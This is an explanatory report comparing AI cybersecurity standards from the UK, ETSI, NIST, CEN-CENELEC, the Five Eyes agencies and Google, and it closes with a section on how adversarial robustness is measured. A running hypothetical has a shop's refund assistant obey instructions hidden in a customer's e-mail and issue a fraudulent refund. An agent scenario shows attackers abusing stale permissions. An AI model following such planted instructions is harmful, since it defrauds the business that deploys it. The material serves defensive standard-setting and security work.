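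| UK *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, January 2025 | The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with the NCSC | Anyone, in a public call for views in 2024 | The UK government |
| ETSI TS 104 223, April 2025 | ETSI's committee on securing AI, starting from the UK code | ETSI's members | The same committee |
| ETSI EN 304 223, December 2025 | The same committee | Anyone, through a national standards body | National standards bodies, by vote |

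Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the 2023 guidelines, which offer advice on design, development, deployment and operation. DSIT made the biggest change to the content by turning the advice into numbered requirements and assigning them to developers, system operators or the people who control the data. After the public consultation, it also added a thirteenth principle, on safely disposing of old data and models.

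ETSI then took only about three months to publish its own version as a Technical Specification, which one of its committees can approve without a national vote. Companies, universities and government departments join ETSI directly, so a company can sit on the committee in its own name. The British origin still shows in the final standard, where ETSI explains that it lists end-users as a separate group because "the voluntary Code" expects other parties to protect them. ETSI doesn't say which code it means, and the UK code isn't in the list of references.

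To become a European Standard, the text needed approval from national standards bodies such as the British Standards Institution (BSI), which still votes in ETSI although the UK has left the EU. *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, by Hall, a DSIT official, describes a consultation session on 6 November 2025 with a range of industry participants. Hall also told organisations familiar with the Technical Specification that they would recognise its principles in the new standard.

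The approval procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December, and ETSI adopted the text the day it closed, so comments that arrived late can't have changed much. The standard contains at least one apparent slip. It defines "affected entities" as people and technologies that AI systems do *not* directly affect, where the drafters presumably meant "indirectly affected".

This produced a standard quickly, but a fairly small group in London had settled most of the content before other countries voted on it. The vote mainly turned a specification into a European Standard, though not a harmonised one. As ETSI (2025) noted in an analysis of the AI Act, a standards body can't publish a harmonised standard on its own initiative, and the Commission had sent its request for AI standards to two other organisations, CEN and CENELEC.

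### Open comments at NIST, national votes at ISO/IEC

NIST has no members and holds no votes. Its staff write a draft, put it online for free, collect comments from anyone who sends them and decide what to change. They also hold workshops, like the one on AI incidents in May 2026, and publish lists of questions, called requests for information, before they write a draft. The shop with the refund assistant could take part by e-mail. It probably won't, because answering forty technical questions takes a specialist several days, and large companies have such specialists on staff.

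In February 2026, NIST's AI center launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST had already asked the public how to secure AI agents, and a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act came out the same month. The initiative supports industry-written standards, open protocols that let agents from different makers work together, and research on agent security. It also aims to strengthen the US position in international standards bodies. NIST is therefore leaving much of the drafting to companies, while it does research and brings people together.

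ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, develop international standards in joint committees. National standards bodies send experts to these committees, and each participating country has one vote, regardless of its size. A text normally goes through a committee draft, a Draft International Standard and a final draft, with comments along the way.

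ISO and IEC's joint subcommittee on information security drafted ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI systems. By 2025 the draft had reached the Draft International Standard stage, in which countries vote on the full text, usually with a final ballot still to come. The standard contains guidance but no requirements, so developers won't be able to get certified for complying with it. It will be useful as a description of threats that countries outside Europe and North America could also vote on.

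### The committee for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC are European standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) for AI. In 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act, and it sent an amended request in 2025. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries attended the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025.

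Working groups of experts write the drafts. Each draft then goes out for an "enquiry", in which countries have 12 weeks to vote and comment. Seventeen partner and liaison organisations, such as trade unions and equality bodies, can also comment, according to adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Normally the committee revises the text after the enquiry and the countries vote again.

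The AI standards may now skip that second vote. They were running so late that the two organisations adopted exceptional measures in October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the enquiry goes well, they can publish a standard without the final vote and leave remaining comments for the next version, which saves months. But outsiders see a full draft only during the enquiry, and if a critic's comment is left for the next version, companies may already have built products around this one.

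The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, covers high-risk AI systems over their whole life and includes measures against attacks specific to AI. It went out for enquiry in May 2026. The German public had until 15 July to comment, and copies of the draft started at 149.80 euros, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN. A separate "trustworthiness framework" in several parts covers robustness. The part on logging also went out for enquiry in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Neither cybersecurity nor robustness has a finished standard yet.

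Only EN 18286, the standard on quality management, has completed the whole process. JTC 21's enquiry on it closed in January 2026, and it was published in July. The Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that takes part in the committee, expects the remaining standards by early 2027 (*The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written*, 2026). That timing is plausible but tight for the cybersecurity draft. At the pace of EN 18286, it would be published in about January 2027 and cited in the spring.

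The European Commission can also refuse to cite a finished standard that falls short of the law, though it won't rewrite the technical content itself. It sends officials to JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials read all the existing drafts. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission said they had found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and the way they fitted together.

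### Why companies take part

Most of these experts are paid only by their employers, so the companies must expect to benefit. One legitimate reason for them to take part is that the committees need their knowledge. A developer that runs a popular model sees attacks that no ministry or university sees, and it knows which defences are too slow or too expensive to use. A committee without such people could easily write a requirement that nobody can meet.

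Cost is another reason large developers take part. Sending an engineer to meetings for two years costs them much less than rebuilding a product to satisfy a badly written rule. A developer benefits further if the final requirement matches what it already does and a rival has to rebuild instead.

A company that follows a harmonised standard can also sell the same product across the EU, while one that uses another method has to prove that the method is good enough. The Romanian news site Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* points out that ready-made standards matter most to small firms, which can't afford to develop their own tests. Those firms are also the least able to spare someone for the committee that writes the standards.

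Companies also work on common positions outside the official bodies. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) began in July 2024 under OASIS Open, an industry standards organisation. Its founders include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Nvidia, Cisco and IBM. Its working groups publish free guidance on the AI supply chain, risk management and secure designs for agents. This guidance is not an official standard, but it can become part of one. OASIS can submit its own specifications to ISO/IEC for approval as international standards, and official drafters can borrow from the members' work.

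This kind of borrowing was common before CoSAI had published much. ETSI's standard has 25 references, including one document each from Google, Cisco, Amazon, OpenAI and Nvidia, all founding members of CoSAI. Google has since given the coalition the risk map from its Secure AI Framework, which ETSI cites. ETSI lists the references as background, so complying with the standard doesn't require following them, but they show whose ideas the drafters consulted.

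### Do companies dominate?

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argues that big tech has too much influence over AI standards. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55 percent came from companies or consultancies (Kroet, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, Euronews, 2025). The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) gives shares of 16 percent for academia and 9 percent for civil society.

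A year later the Commission gave the Ombudsman a rather different account, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's own group on inclusiveness had sent out in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

Both counts could be right. The campaigners group consultants with companies, while the questionnaire has a category for independents that may well include self-employed consultants. A consultant might work for an AI developer, a government or nobody in particular, and which group has the majority depends on how consultants are classified. Outsiders can't settle this because the questionnaire results are on an internal platform that requires a login.

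Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. Countries vote in the enquiry and companies don't, but the working group has already written the text by then. People who came every fortnight with proposed wording have had far more effect on it than people who read the draft once. WITNESS, which joined through BSI in March 2026, describes rooms full of company representatives and attributes this to the time, patience and technical knowledge the work demands. It campaigns for more public-interest groups in the process, so it isn't neutral, but its explanation fits what participation requires.

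Civil society has some substantive roles. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU pays part of the cost, giving an average of 1.37 million euros a year to ANEC and 366,000 to the trade union confederation. But that money has to cover all their standards work, of which AI is only a small part.

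The campaigners' case is also stronger for standards on fundamental rights and bias than for cybersecurity standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) objects mainly to private bodies making decisions about rights and bias, where a company may save money by doing less for the people its system judges. In cybersecurity the interests overlap more, because developers also want to keep criminals out of their models. Conflict is more likely between businesses. If a shop uses a developer's model as a refund assistant, the developer would prefer a standard that makes the shop limit what the assistant can do, while the shop would prefer one that makes the developer build a model that is harder to trick. The developer is likely to have an engineer in the working group that writes the standard, but the shop probably isn't.

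### What the public can see

CEN and CENELEC don't allow working documents to be shared outside the participating bodies. When participants pass on information that isn't in the official minutes, the code of conduct also bars them from revealing who else was present or whom those people work for. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission replied that it didn't hold them. Some of its officials can log in to the committee's platform, but the member list there shows only which national body appointed each expert.

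The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. The group's legal argument relies on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The group argues that if the standards are law, the public should be able to see who writes them and how.

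The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It argued that drafts and minutes therefore fall outside the 2024 judgment, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. It also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because this would shut out every company that makes AI systems.

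This is a good reason not to copy the conflict-of-interest rule, but it doesn't justify keeping employers' names secret, because publishing them would exclude nobody. In response to the demand to publish the names, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model. It's hard to see what that effect would be, since people don't buy standards to find out who took part in writing them.

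CEN and CENELEC sent their own reply, which the Commission attached. They pointed to the public enquiry, which is open to all interested parties through the national bodies, and said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI work. Their examples were a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. People can use these to follow the timetable, but not to find out who proposed a particular requirement or who got it removed.

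In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, asked to meet to discuss what legal means the Commission has to demand more openness. She closed the case on 25 November. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the standards bodies and reviews the substance of their work. But she asked it to use the means it has to encourage more transparent procedures, and made a series of suggestions.

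The Ombudsman thus accepted that the Commission had done its job, but supported the campaigners' call for more openness. The Ombudsman can't force anyone to act on that, though a change in the law might do more. Gândul reports that the Commission has proposed making about 3,650 harmonised standards free to read, widening participation and cutting the average time to write a European standard from six years to four. Parliament and the member states still have to agree. Free access to finished standards would help the shop a great deal, but it wouldn't open the drafting meetings.

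### Who copies whom

The European baseline draws heavily on American and British work. Of the 25 references in ETSI's standard, five come from US federal agencies, three of them from NIST, and two come from UK authorities. With the five company documents and the material from MITRE and OWASP included, American sources far outnumber those from EU institutions. The drafters weren't always careful in choosing sources, citing both the second draft of NIST's AI risk framework and the final version that replaced it.

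They cite nothing from China. China's AI Safety Governance Framework shares some of their technical vocabulary, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks, but the scope is very different. China's national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services took effect in November 2025, and the risks it lists include content that goes against "core socialist values". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and here it also covers political control of what a model writes. A European committee could borrow the parts about protecting training data, but could hardly cite the whole document.

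China, the US and European countries all send experts to ISO/IEC and vote on its standards. China adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a national standard in 2024. The European Commission examined the same text and decided that it did not satisfy the AI Act's article on quality management.

The main problem was that ISO and the AI Act define "risk" differently. ISO's management standards generally define it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organisation's own. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If a lender's model wrongly rejects a few hundred applicants but the lender loses little business, the lender might record a small risk under the ISO definition and a serious one under the Act. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that wants to sell a high-risk system in the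 EU therefore still has to follow EN 18286 or prove in some other way that it meets the law.

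## What the standards require of developers and operators

ETSI's baseline standard is 16 pages, of which the requirements fill only six. They range from training staff to deleting models no longer in use, and they apply to any AI system intended for deployment. The American equivalents are more detailed but unfinished. None of these documents sets a minimum for how well a model must resist attack, which is probably what buyers most want to know.

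### Five phases and 13 principles

ETSI groups its requirements by the phases of a system's life.

| Phase | Principles | Example of a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats. 2. Design for security as well as performance. 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks. 4. Enable human responsibility. | Developers and operators analyse the threats to their system |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets. 6. Secure the infrastructure. 7. Secure the supply chain. 8. Document data, models and prompts. 9. Test and evaluate. | Developers test a system before releasing it |
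| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities. | Operators tell users how the system will use their data |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations. 12. Monitor behaviour. | Operators log what the system and its users do |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly. | Developers and operators delete data when they retire a system |

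These principles contain 72 numbered provisions, 49 of which include at least one "shall". An organisation that claims to comply must meet every "shall" that applies to it, but "should" marks only a recommendation.

The difference between "shall" (required) and "should" (recommended) sometimes matters a great deal. Operators must keep logs but are only advised to analyse them, so an operator could comply even if nobody read the logs that recorded a theft. Developers must test what they release, but independent testers are only recommended. The wording is inconsistent in one place, where developers "shall" keep an audit trail that covers prompts but, under a later provision, "should" have a log of changes to system prompts. An auditor would probably hold them to the stricter version.

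### Who has to do what

ETSI gives most of the duties to developers and system operators. A third group, data custodians, controls who may use the data and keeps it intact. One organisation can belong to all three groups.

Developers and operators both have to analyse threats and manage the risks. Their threat modelling should cover attacks such as data poisoning, membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data) and model inversion (working out sensitive facts about that data from the model's answers). The examples leave out prompt injection, which appears only in the standard's introduction, although OWASP had ranked it first more than two years before ETSI adopted the text. The omission is strange, even though the examples aren't a complete list and any competent threat model of a chatbot would include prompt injection anyway.

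If developers find a threat that they can't resolve, they have to tell the operators, who have to tell the users. This is one of the most useful provisions in the standard, because some weaknesses have no patch, and an operator who knows about one can at least design the rest of the system to account for it.

Developers and operators also have to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs to function. This is the principle of least privilege, and it's the main protection against a model that someone has tricked. ETSI leaves developers and operators to work out which permissions the system needs.

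All three groups must keep an inventory of their assets and how those assets depend on each other. Developers who pass on parts of a model must also publish cryptographic hashes for them. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. A buyer can compute the hash of a downloaded model and compare it with the published one. A match shows that the file is the one the developer released, but that file could still contain a backdoor.

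Developers and operators who use a released model have to re-run evaluations on it instead of relying on the publisher's results. Operators then have to test the complete system before deployment, with support from the developer. Both steps make sense because a model that behaved well in the developer's tests may behave differently with another system prompt and a function that lets it issue refunds. ETSI doesn't specify which evaluations to run.

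When a system reaches the end of its life, developers and operators must involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. A second provision on disposal is badly worded. Read literally, it requires a company that shares ownership of a model with a partner to destroy the model. The drafters presumably meant that the company should destroy copies it no longer needs.

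### What does "withstand" mean?

Provision 5.1.2-2 is the closest that ETSI comes to a robustness requirement. It requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks", as well as unexpected inputs and system failures. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, but it doesn't define "withstand". It doesn't specify which attacks to test, how many attempts the attacker gets, or how often an attack may succeed.

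ETSI concedes in provision 5.1.3-4 that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" whatever controls people apply. Nobody can comply if "withstand" means stopping every attack, but nearly everybody can if it only means making an effort. The most workable reading is that an organisation has to show which attacks it prepared for, what it did about them and why it accepts the remaining risk. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 supports this reading, since it lets operators consider cost and their own risk tolerance when they choose controls, although under it each company effectively sets its own threshold.

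There are good reasons for the standard to describe an outcome without setting a numerical pass mark. Attacks change faster than standards do, and a pass mark based on the attacks of 2023 would have been of little use for judging AI agents. The standard also has to fit very different systems. A spam filter that lets through one hostile message in a hundred is doing well, but an assistant that sends money in response to one fraudulent e-mail in a hundred could be ruinous, because thieves can send as many as they like. A fixed test would also tempt developers to train their models to pass it.

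The main argument against this wording is that two competent auditors can disagree about the same system. Suppose the refund assistant's model resisted 970 of the 1,000 known prompt injections its developer tested. One auditor reads the test report, sees a serious effort and passes the system. Another spends an afternoon rewording the kettle e-mail, gets a refund on the ninth try and fails it. Both can cite provision 5.1.2-2 to support their decision. Buyers can't tell which of two compliant products is harder to trick, and a developer who spent a year on robustness gets the same label as one who spent a week.

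Standards in other fields do set numbers, such as a 30-minute rating for a fire door, but attackers, unlike fires, adapt to defences. A universal pass mark for AI would probably be a mistake for now. ETSI could still have required developers to publish the attacks they tried, the number of tries they allowed and the share that succeeded, without setting a limit on that share. Such figures have their own problems, depending on how people measure robustness, but they would give the two auditors more to discuss than the meaning of a verb. ETSI's companion specification on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, may also help auditors reach more similar conclusions.

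### NIST's control overlays

US federal agencies protect their computer systems with controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a large catalogue of safeguards. A control overlay is a selection of these controls adapted to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes overlays for AI because AI runs on ordinary IT infrastructure and many organisations already know how to apply the catalogue and check the results.

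NIST published a concept paper for the AI overlays in August 2025. The project was called COSAiS, short for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, until 20 October 2026. Its page is now NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, or COSIS, because of the president's order on terminology. The page lists five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
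- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents that work together
- security controls for AI developers

In January NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the predictive overlay, with 11 sample entries and 48 more controls that it might add. Each entry gives the control's name, the life-cycle phases it applies to, any assumptions, AI-specific advice and the numbers of the relevant attacks in NIST's taxonomy. It also shows whether the control is already in NIST's baseline for systems of "moderate impact", where a failure would do serious but not catastrophic damage.

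The entry for control AC-06, least privilege, shows how this works. The control is in the moderate baseline, so NIST assumes that the organisation already uses it. The new text applies it to services, models and AI agents as well as people, and suggests separate accounts for the systems that train, run and monitor a model, with access only to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. The entry refers to two kinds of poisoning attack in the taxonomy. It is much easier for an auditor to check whether the training system has its own account than whether a model "withstands" attacks.

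NIST doesn't set a robustness threshold either, but it comes closer to one than ETSI does. Under the entry for SA-15(01), on quality metrics, organisations aren't expected to deploy a model that misses the metrics they have defined. Those metrics can include resilience to known attacks. An organisation can choose an easy target, but an inspector can then ask why it did so.

The outline also has weaknesses. It assumes that the full moderate baseline is already in place, which is almost certainly untrue of a small organisation. None of the 11 entries changes the wording of a control, and ten only add explanatory text. One entry compares detecting hostile commands in a model's input to detecting SQL injection. The comparison may hold for sensor readings from machinery, one of the outline's two example uses, but it's more doubtful for the other, a model that screens job applicants' CVs, particularly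 if that model is a language model.

The schedule for the overlays has slipped repeatedly. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved this to between April and June 2026. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk group, expected the predictive overlay in the summer and the one for agents by early autumn. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports that she also said NIST's standards can't keep pace with AI. The project page, updated on 20 October, still listed no public draft. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027.

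### The Cyber AI Profile

Specialists use the overlays to apply particular controls. NIST's other project is for people who run a security programme and have to decide what to work on. It starts from the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's voluntary guide for organisations of any kind, which lists 106 desired outcomes. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025; NIST IR 8596), a preliminary draft, adds notes on AI to these outcomes.

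The draft divides its notes into three focus areas: "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI to protect other systems, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. Only Secure has the same subject as ETSI's standard. For each outcome, the draft gives every focus area a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational). For example, the outcome that an organisation understands and communicates which services it depends on has priority 1 under Secure, 2 under Defend and 3 under Thwart. It has high priority under Secure because people need to know which parts of the business rely on AI and what to do when the AI makes a mistake.

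Megas and colleagues call this ranking a "subjective exercise". NIST received over 1,400 comments on the draft, some of which asked for clearer priority levels or an explanation of how NIST had chosen them. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public session in April, says the agency would prefer to drop the priorities altogether. It argues that hospitals and retailers have different needs, and that a ranking would soon be out of date. A low ranking could also make it harder for a security team to get money for something its organisation badly needs.

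These arguments are much the same as those for leaving a number out of ETSI's provision 5.1.2-2, and following them has a similar drawback. Large organisations can set their own priorities, but a small one with a week for AI security would get 106 outcomes and no advice on which to do first. Keeping the ranking and labelling it as a rough starting point would probably help more people than it misled.

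NIST also wants to replace the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which appears throughout the draft, with a statement that it found no considerations specific to AI, because readers disagreed about what counts as standard. Some commenters wanted agreed minimums instead, for example on how to limit an agent's privileges. In November 2026 the project page, now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

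### Stricter advice for agents

Six security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance on AI agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. This guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), is much more cautious than the other documents. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never to give them broad access. It also suggests that organisations consider whether a simpler solution would do, or whether the task is worth doing at all.

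In one of its scenarios, which is close to the refund assistant, a company uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up accounts. The company adds a scheduling tool from another supplier without properly checking the tool's privileges, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over the tool and uses those old permissions to reach account functions. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because the company hasn't separated its agents well enough. The attacker doesn't have to trick a language model at any point, so a more robust model wouldn't have prevented the theft.

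The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend checking permissions at every request, keeping agents from editing their own logs and giving them little autonomy at first. A person should approve any action that would do a lot of damage or be hard to undo, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. ETSI only recommends building in the means for human oversight, but it requires organisations that rely on oversight to control a risk to back it up with technical measures.

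The guidance has a section for each stage of an agent's life and identifies which groups (developers, vendors or operators) each section concerns most. But it makes more than 100 recommendations on building and running agents, and few organisations will follow them all. Nobody has set a threshold, partly because test results for agents can vary with small changes in wording and may not reflect real conditions. The agencies conclude that reliable validation is "nearly impossible" for now.

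### Google's framework

Google launched its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023. It covers 15 risks and assigns controls to "model creators", "model consumers" or both. For example, creators have to clean their training data, and both have to keep an inventory. A newer version adds controls for agents. After customers asked how to put SAIF into practice, Google Cloud published a technical paper. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) lists what Google already does under each control and what it leaves to the customer.

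The paper is partly an advertisement, since most of its suggestions are Google products. But it covers specific settings, which the official documents don't. For instance, Curry and Beanish note that Google's AI platform doesn't log users' prompts or the model's responses by default, except to monitor for abuse. That protects privacy, but an operator who assumes the platform records everything would have little evidence to examine after an attack.

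### Which document covers which duty

In the table, "outcome" means that the Cyber AI Profile lists the result to achieve but not a specific method.

| Duty | ETSI's standard | NIST's overlay outline | Cyber AI Profile | Guidance on agents | SAIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse threats | Required | Sample entry | Outcome | Recommended | Risk map |
| Grant only the permissions needed | Required | Sample entry | Outcome | Recommended | Control |
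| Keep an inventory | Required | Assumed from the baseline | Outcome | For agents and bought-in parts | Control |
| Let others verify components | Hashes required | Proposed entry | Outcome | Recommended | Control |
| Test security | Required | Sample entry | Outcome | Recommended | Control |
| Keep logs | Required | Proposed entry | Outcome | Recommended | Control for agents |
| Have a person approve risky actions | Oversight recommended | Agent overlay still to come | Mentioned | Recommended | Control for agents |
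| Delete data and models after use | Required | Assumed from the baseline | Outcome | Not covered | Users' data only |
| Meet a minimum level of robustness | No figure | Organisation sets its own | No figure | No figure | No figure |

### The duties applied to the refund assistant

The shop is the refund assistant's system operator. Under ETSI's definitions, it is also a data custodian, because it controls the customers' e-mails and orders. It may be a developer too, because that group includes anyone who adapts an AI system, and the shop wrote a system prompt and connected a refund function. An auditor who took this view could expect the shop to train its staff in secure coding for AI and set up a separate development environment. The definitions don't make clear whether the shop is a developer, so it should ask before it claims to comply.

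The developer has to test the model before launch. It also has to tell the shop that the assistant sometimes follows instructions hidden in an e-mail, and that the developer has no complete fix. The shop has to write down why it wants the assistant and what could go wrong, and carry out due diligence on the developer. It should also make sure the developer follows the standard. A shop is unlikely to be able to inspect a large AI company, so in practice this probably means asking for a written statement that the company complies.

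The shop's most valuable duty is the one on permissions. It can meet much of this duty by limiting refunds to the card used for the purchase. The developer can't do that, because only the shop controls the payment system.

The shop then has to test the assistant itself. It can't evaluate the model as thoroughly as the developer can, but it can connect a test copy of the assistant to a fake refund function and send it a few hundred hostile e-mails. It should repeat this test after each major update. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may decide when the model changes. ETSI requires the shop to warn users before an update, but only recommends that developers offer previews and fixed versions, so the shop should get advance notice written into its contract.

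The duty to tell users about unresolved threats is awkward here, because the shop's customers are users and one of them may be the thief. ETSI recommends "detailed descriptions of the risks", which would help anyone planning to copy the kettle e-mail. It would be more sensible to give staff the details and customers a general warning that the assistant can make mistakes and that a person can review its decisions.

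Once the assistant is running, the shop must log what it does. Reading the logs is recommended but optional. Both companies need a tested plan for incidents and a published policy for reporting flaws, so that a researcher who finds the kettle trick knows where to report it.

If the shop replaces the assistant, it has to delete the stored data and the configuration, including the system prompt. It should also cancel the assistant's access to the order database. The developer will keep the model, since other customers use it. If the developer has trained the model on the shop's e-mails, deleting the files won't remove what the model learned from them. ETSI requires the shop to tell customers whether their data will be used for retraining, so the shop needs to find this out from the developer before the first e-mail arrives.

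## How robustness is measured

The two auditors in the last section disagreed about a model that had resisted 970 of 1,000 prompt injections. That number means little without knowing who wrote the injections and how hard they tried. Researchers have the most experience with image classifiers, models that sort pictures into classes. For these models, they can state exactly what an attacker may do, and sometimes prove that no such attack will work. Nobody can do this for language models yet, so testers count how many attacks succeed.

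### The worst change within a limit

Suppose the shop uses an image classifier to decide whether the kettle in a customer's photo has a crack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave a definition of how badly such a model does under attack. With a limit on the size of the attacker's change, it reads:

robust error = average over (x, y) of [ max over δ with size(δ) ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

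- x is the photo, stored as a long list of colour values, and y is the right answer, here "intact".
- θ (theta) stands for the model's weights.
- δ (delta) is the change that the attacker adds to the photo.
- ε (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker may make.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.

The "max" selects the permitted change that gives the largest L on that photo, and the average covers all the photos the model might receive. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the robust error is the share of photos the attacker can make the model misjudge. Researchers usually report robust accuracy instead, the share the model gets right whatever the attacker does within the limit.

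The size of a change also needs a definition. A common choice is ℓ∞ ("L-infinity"), the biggest change to any single colour value. On a scale from 0 to 255, an attacker limited to an ε of 8/255 can shift every value in the photo by up to 8, which people barely notice. Another choice is ℓ2, the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on ℓ2 allows a large change to a few values or a tiny change to many.

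Real attackers don't have to stay within the limit. A customer who draws a crack with an image editor goes far beyond any usual ε, though the drawing would probably fool the shop's staff as well. A sticker on the kettle also exceeds the limit, and it might fool only the model. The shop can't infer from a high robust accuracy how the model would handle either trick.

### Training against the worst case

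Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so attackers and testers search for it. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which starts from a random point within the limit. The program calculates which way to change each colour value to raise the loss, takes a small step in that direction, moves the photo back within the limit if necessary, and repeats.

Adversarial training runs this search during training. For each batch of photos, the program first looks for the most damaging changes, then adjusts the weights so that the model does better on the changed photos. In the formula, the search chooses δ to make L as large as possible, and the training then chooses θ to make that largest L as small as possible.

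This minimises the robust error only approximately, because the search may miss a worse change. To see how likely that was, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The final losses were close together with no outliers, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the search had not missed a much worse change.

This training makes robust models less accurate when nobody is attacking them. Papers on robust models rarely show how much accuracy is lost, because they compare their models with other robust ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculated the difference for 186 robust models. On ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, the robust models scored 8.5 percentage points lower on average than ordinary models with the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, which contains small pictures in 100 classes, the gap was about 14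 points where an exact match was available. The very few robust models that beat their ordinary counterparts did so by less than half a point.

If the shop's kettle model lost 8.5 points of accuracy, it would misjudge about 85 more of every thousand photos from honest customers. A shop that meets one or two photo fraudsters a month would probably do better with the ordinary model and a person who checks expensive claims. The loss of accuracy is shrinking, though. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6 percent ordinary accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4 percent.

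### Tested robustness

Most published figures for robust accuracy come from testing. They mean that particular attacks failed to find a harmful change, but someone could still find one with a better attack.

Scores on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, regularly fall when someone finds a better attack. The leaderboard tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also lists the lowest score anyone has obtained by other means. On CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and lorries), a better attack cut one model's robust accuracy from 75.3 percent under AutoAttack to 73.1. Another model fell from 71.3 to 64.2, and a third from 18.5 to 7.4. The current ImageNet leader uses the same defence as the model that fell to 73.1, so its score may also be slightly too high.

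Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that a tester who uses AutoAttack can't tell a strong defence from a weak attack, because the result doesn't show how close the attack came to the worst case. Their own combinations of attacks came at least as close as AutoAttack on most of the 13 models they tried.

They also object to testing at a single ε. One model may be more robust to very small changes and another to slightly larger ones, so the choice of ε can decide which ranks higher. When Scionis and colleagues varied it, all ten ImageNet models they compared moved by at least two places in the ranking. They would rather plot robust accuracy for every size of change. A curve is more informative, but it makes a pass mark awkward to write because it doesn't give a single number to compare with the mark.

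### Certified robustness

A certified result is a proof that no change within a given radius can alter the model's answer, whatever attack people invent later. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to get such a proof for any classifier, including very large ones.

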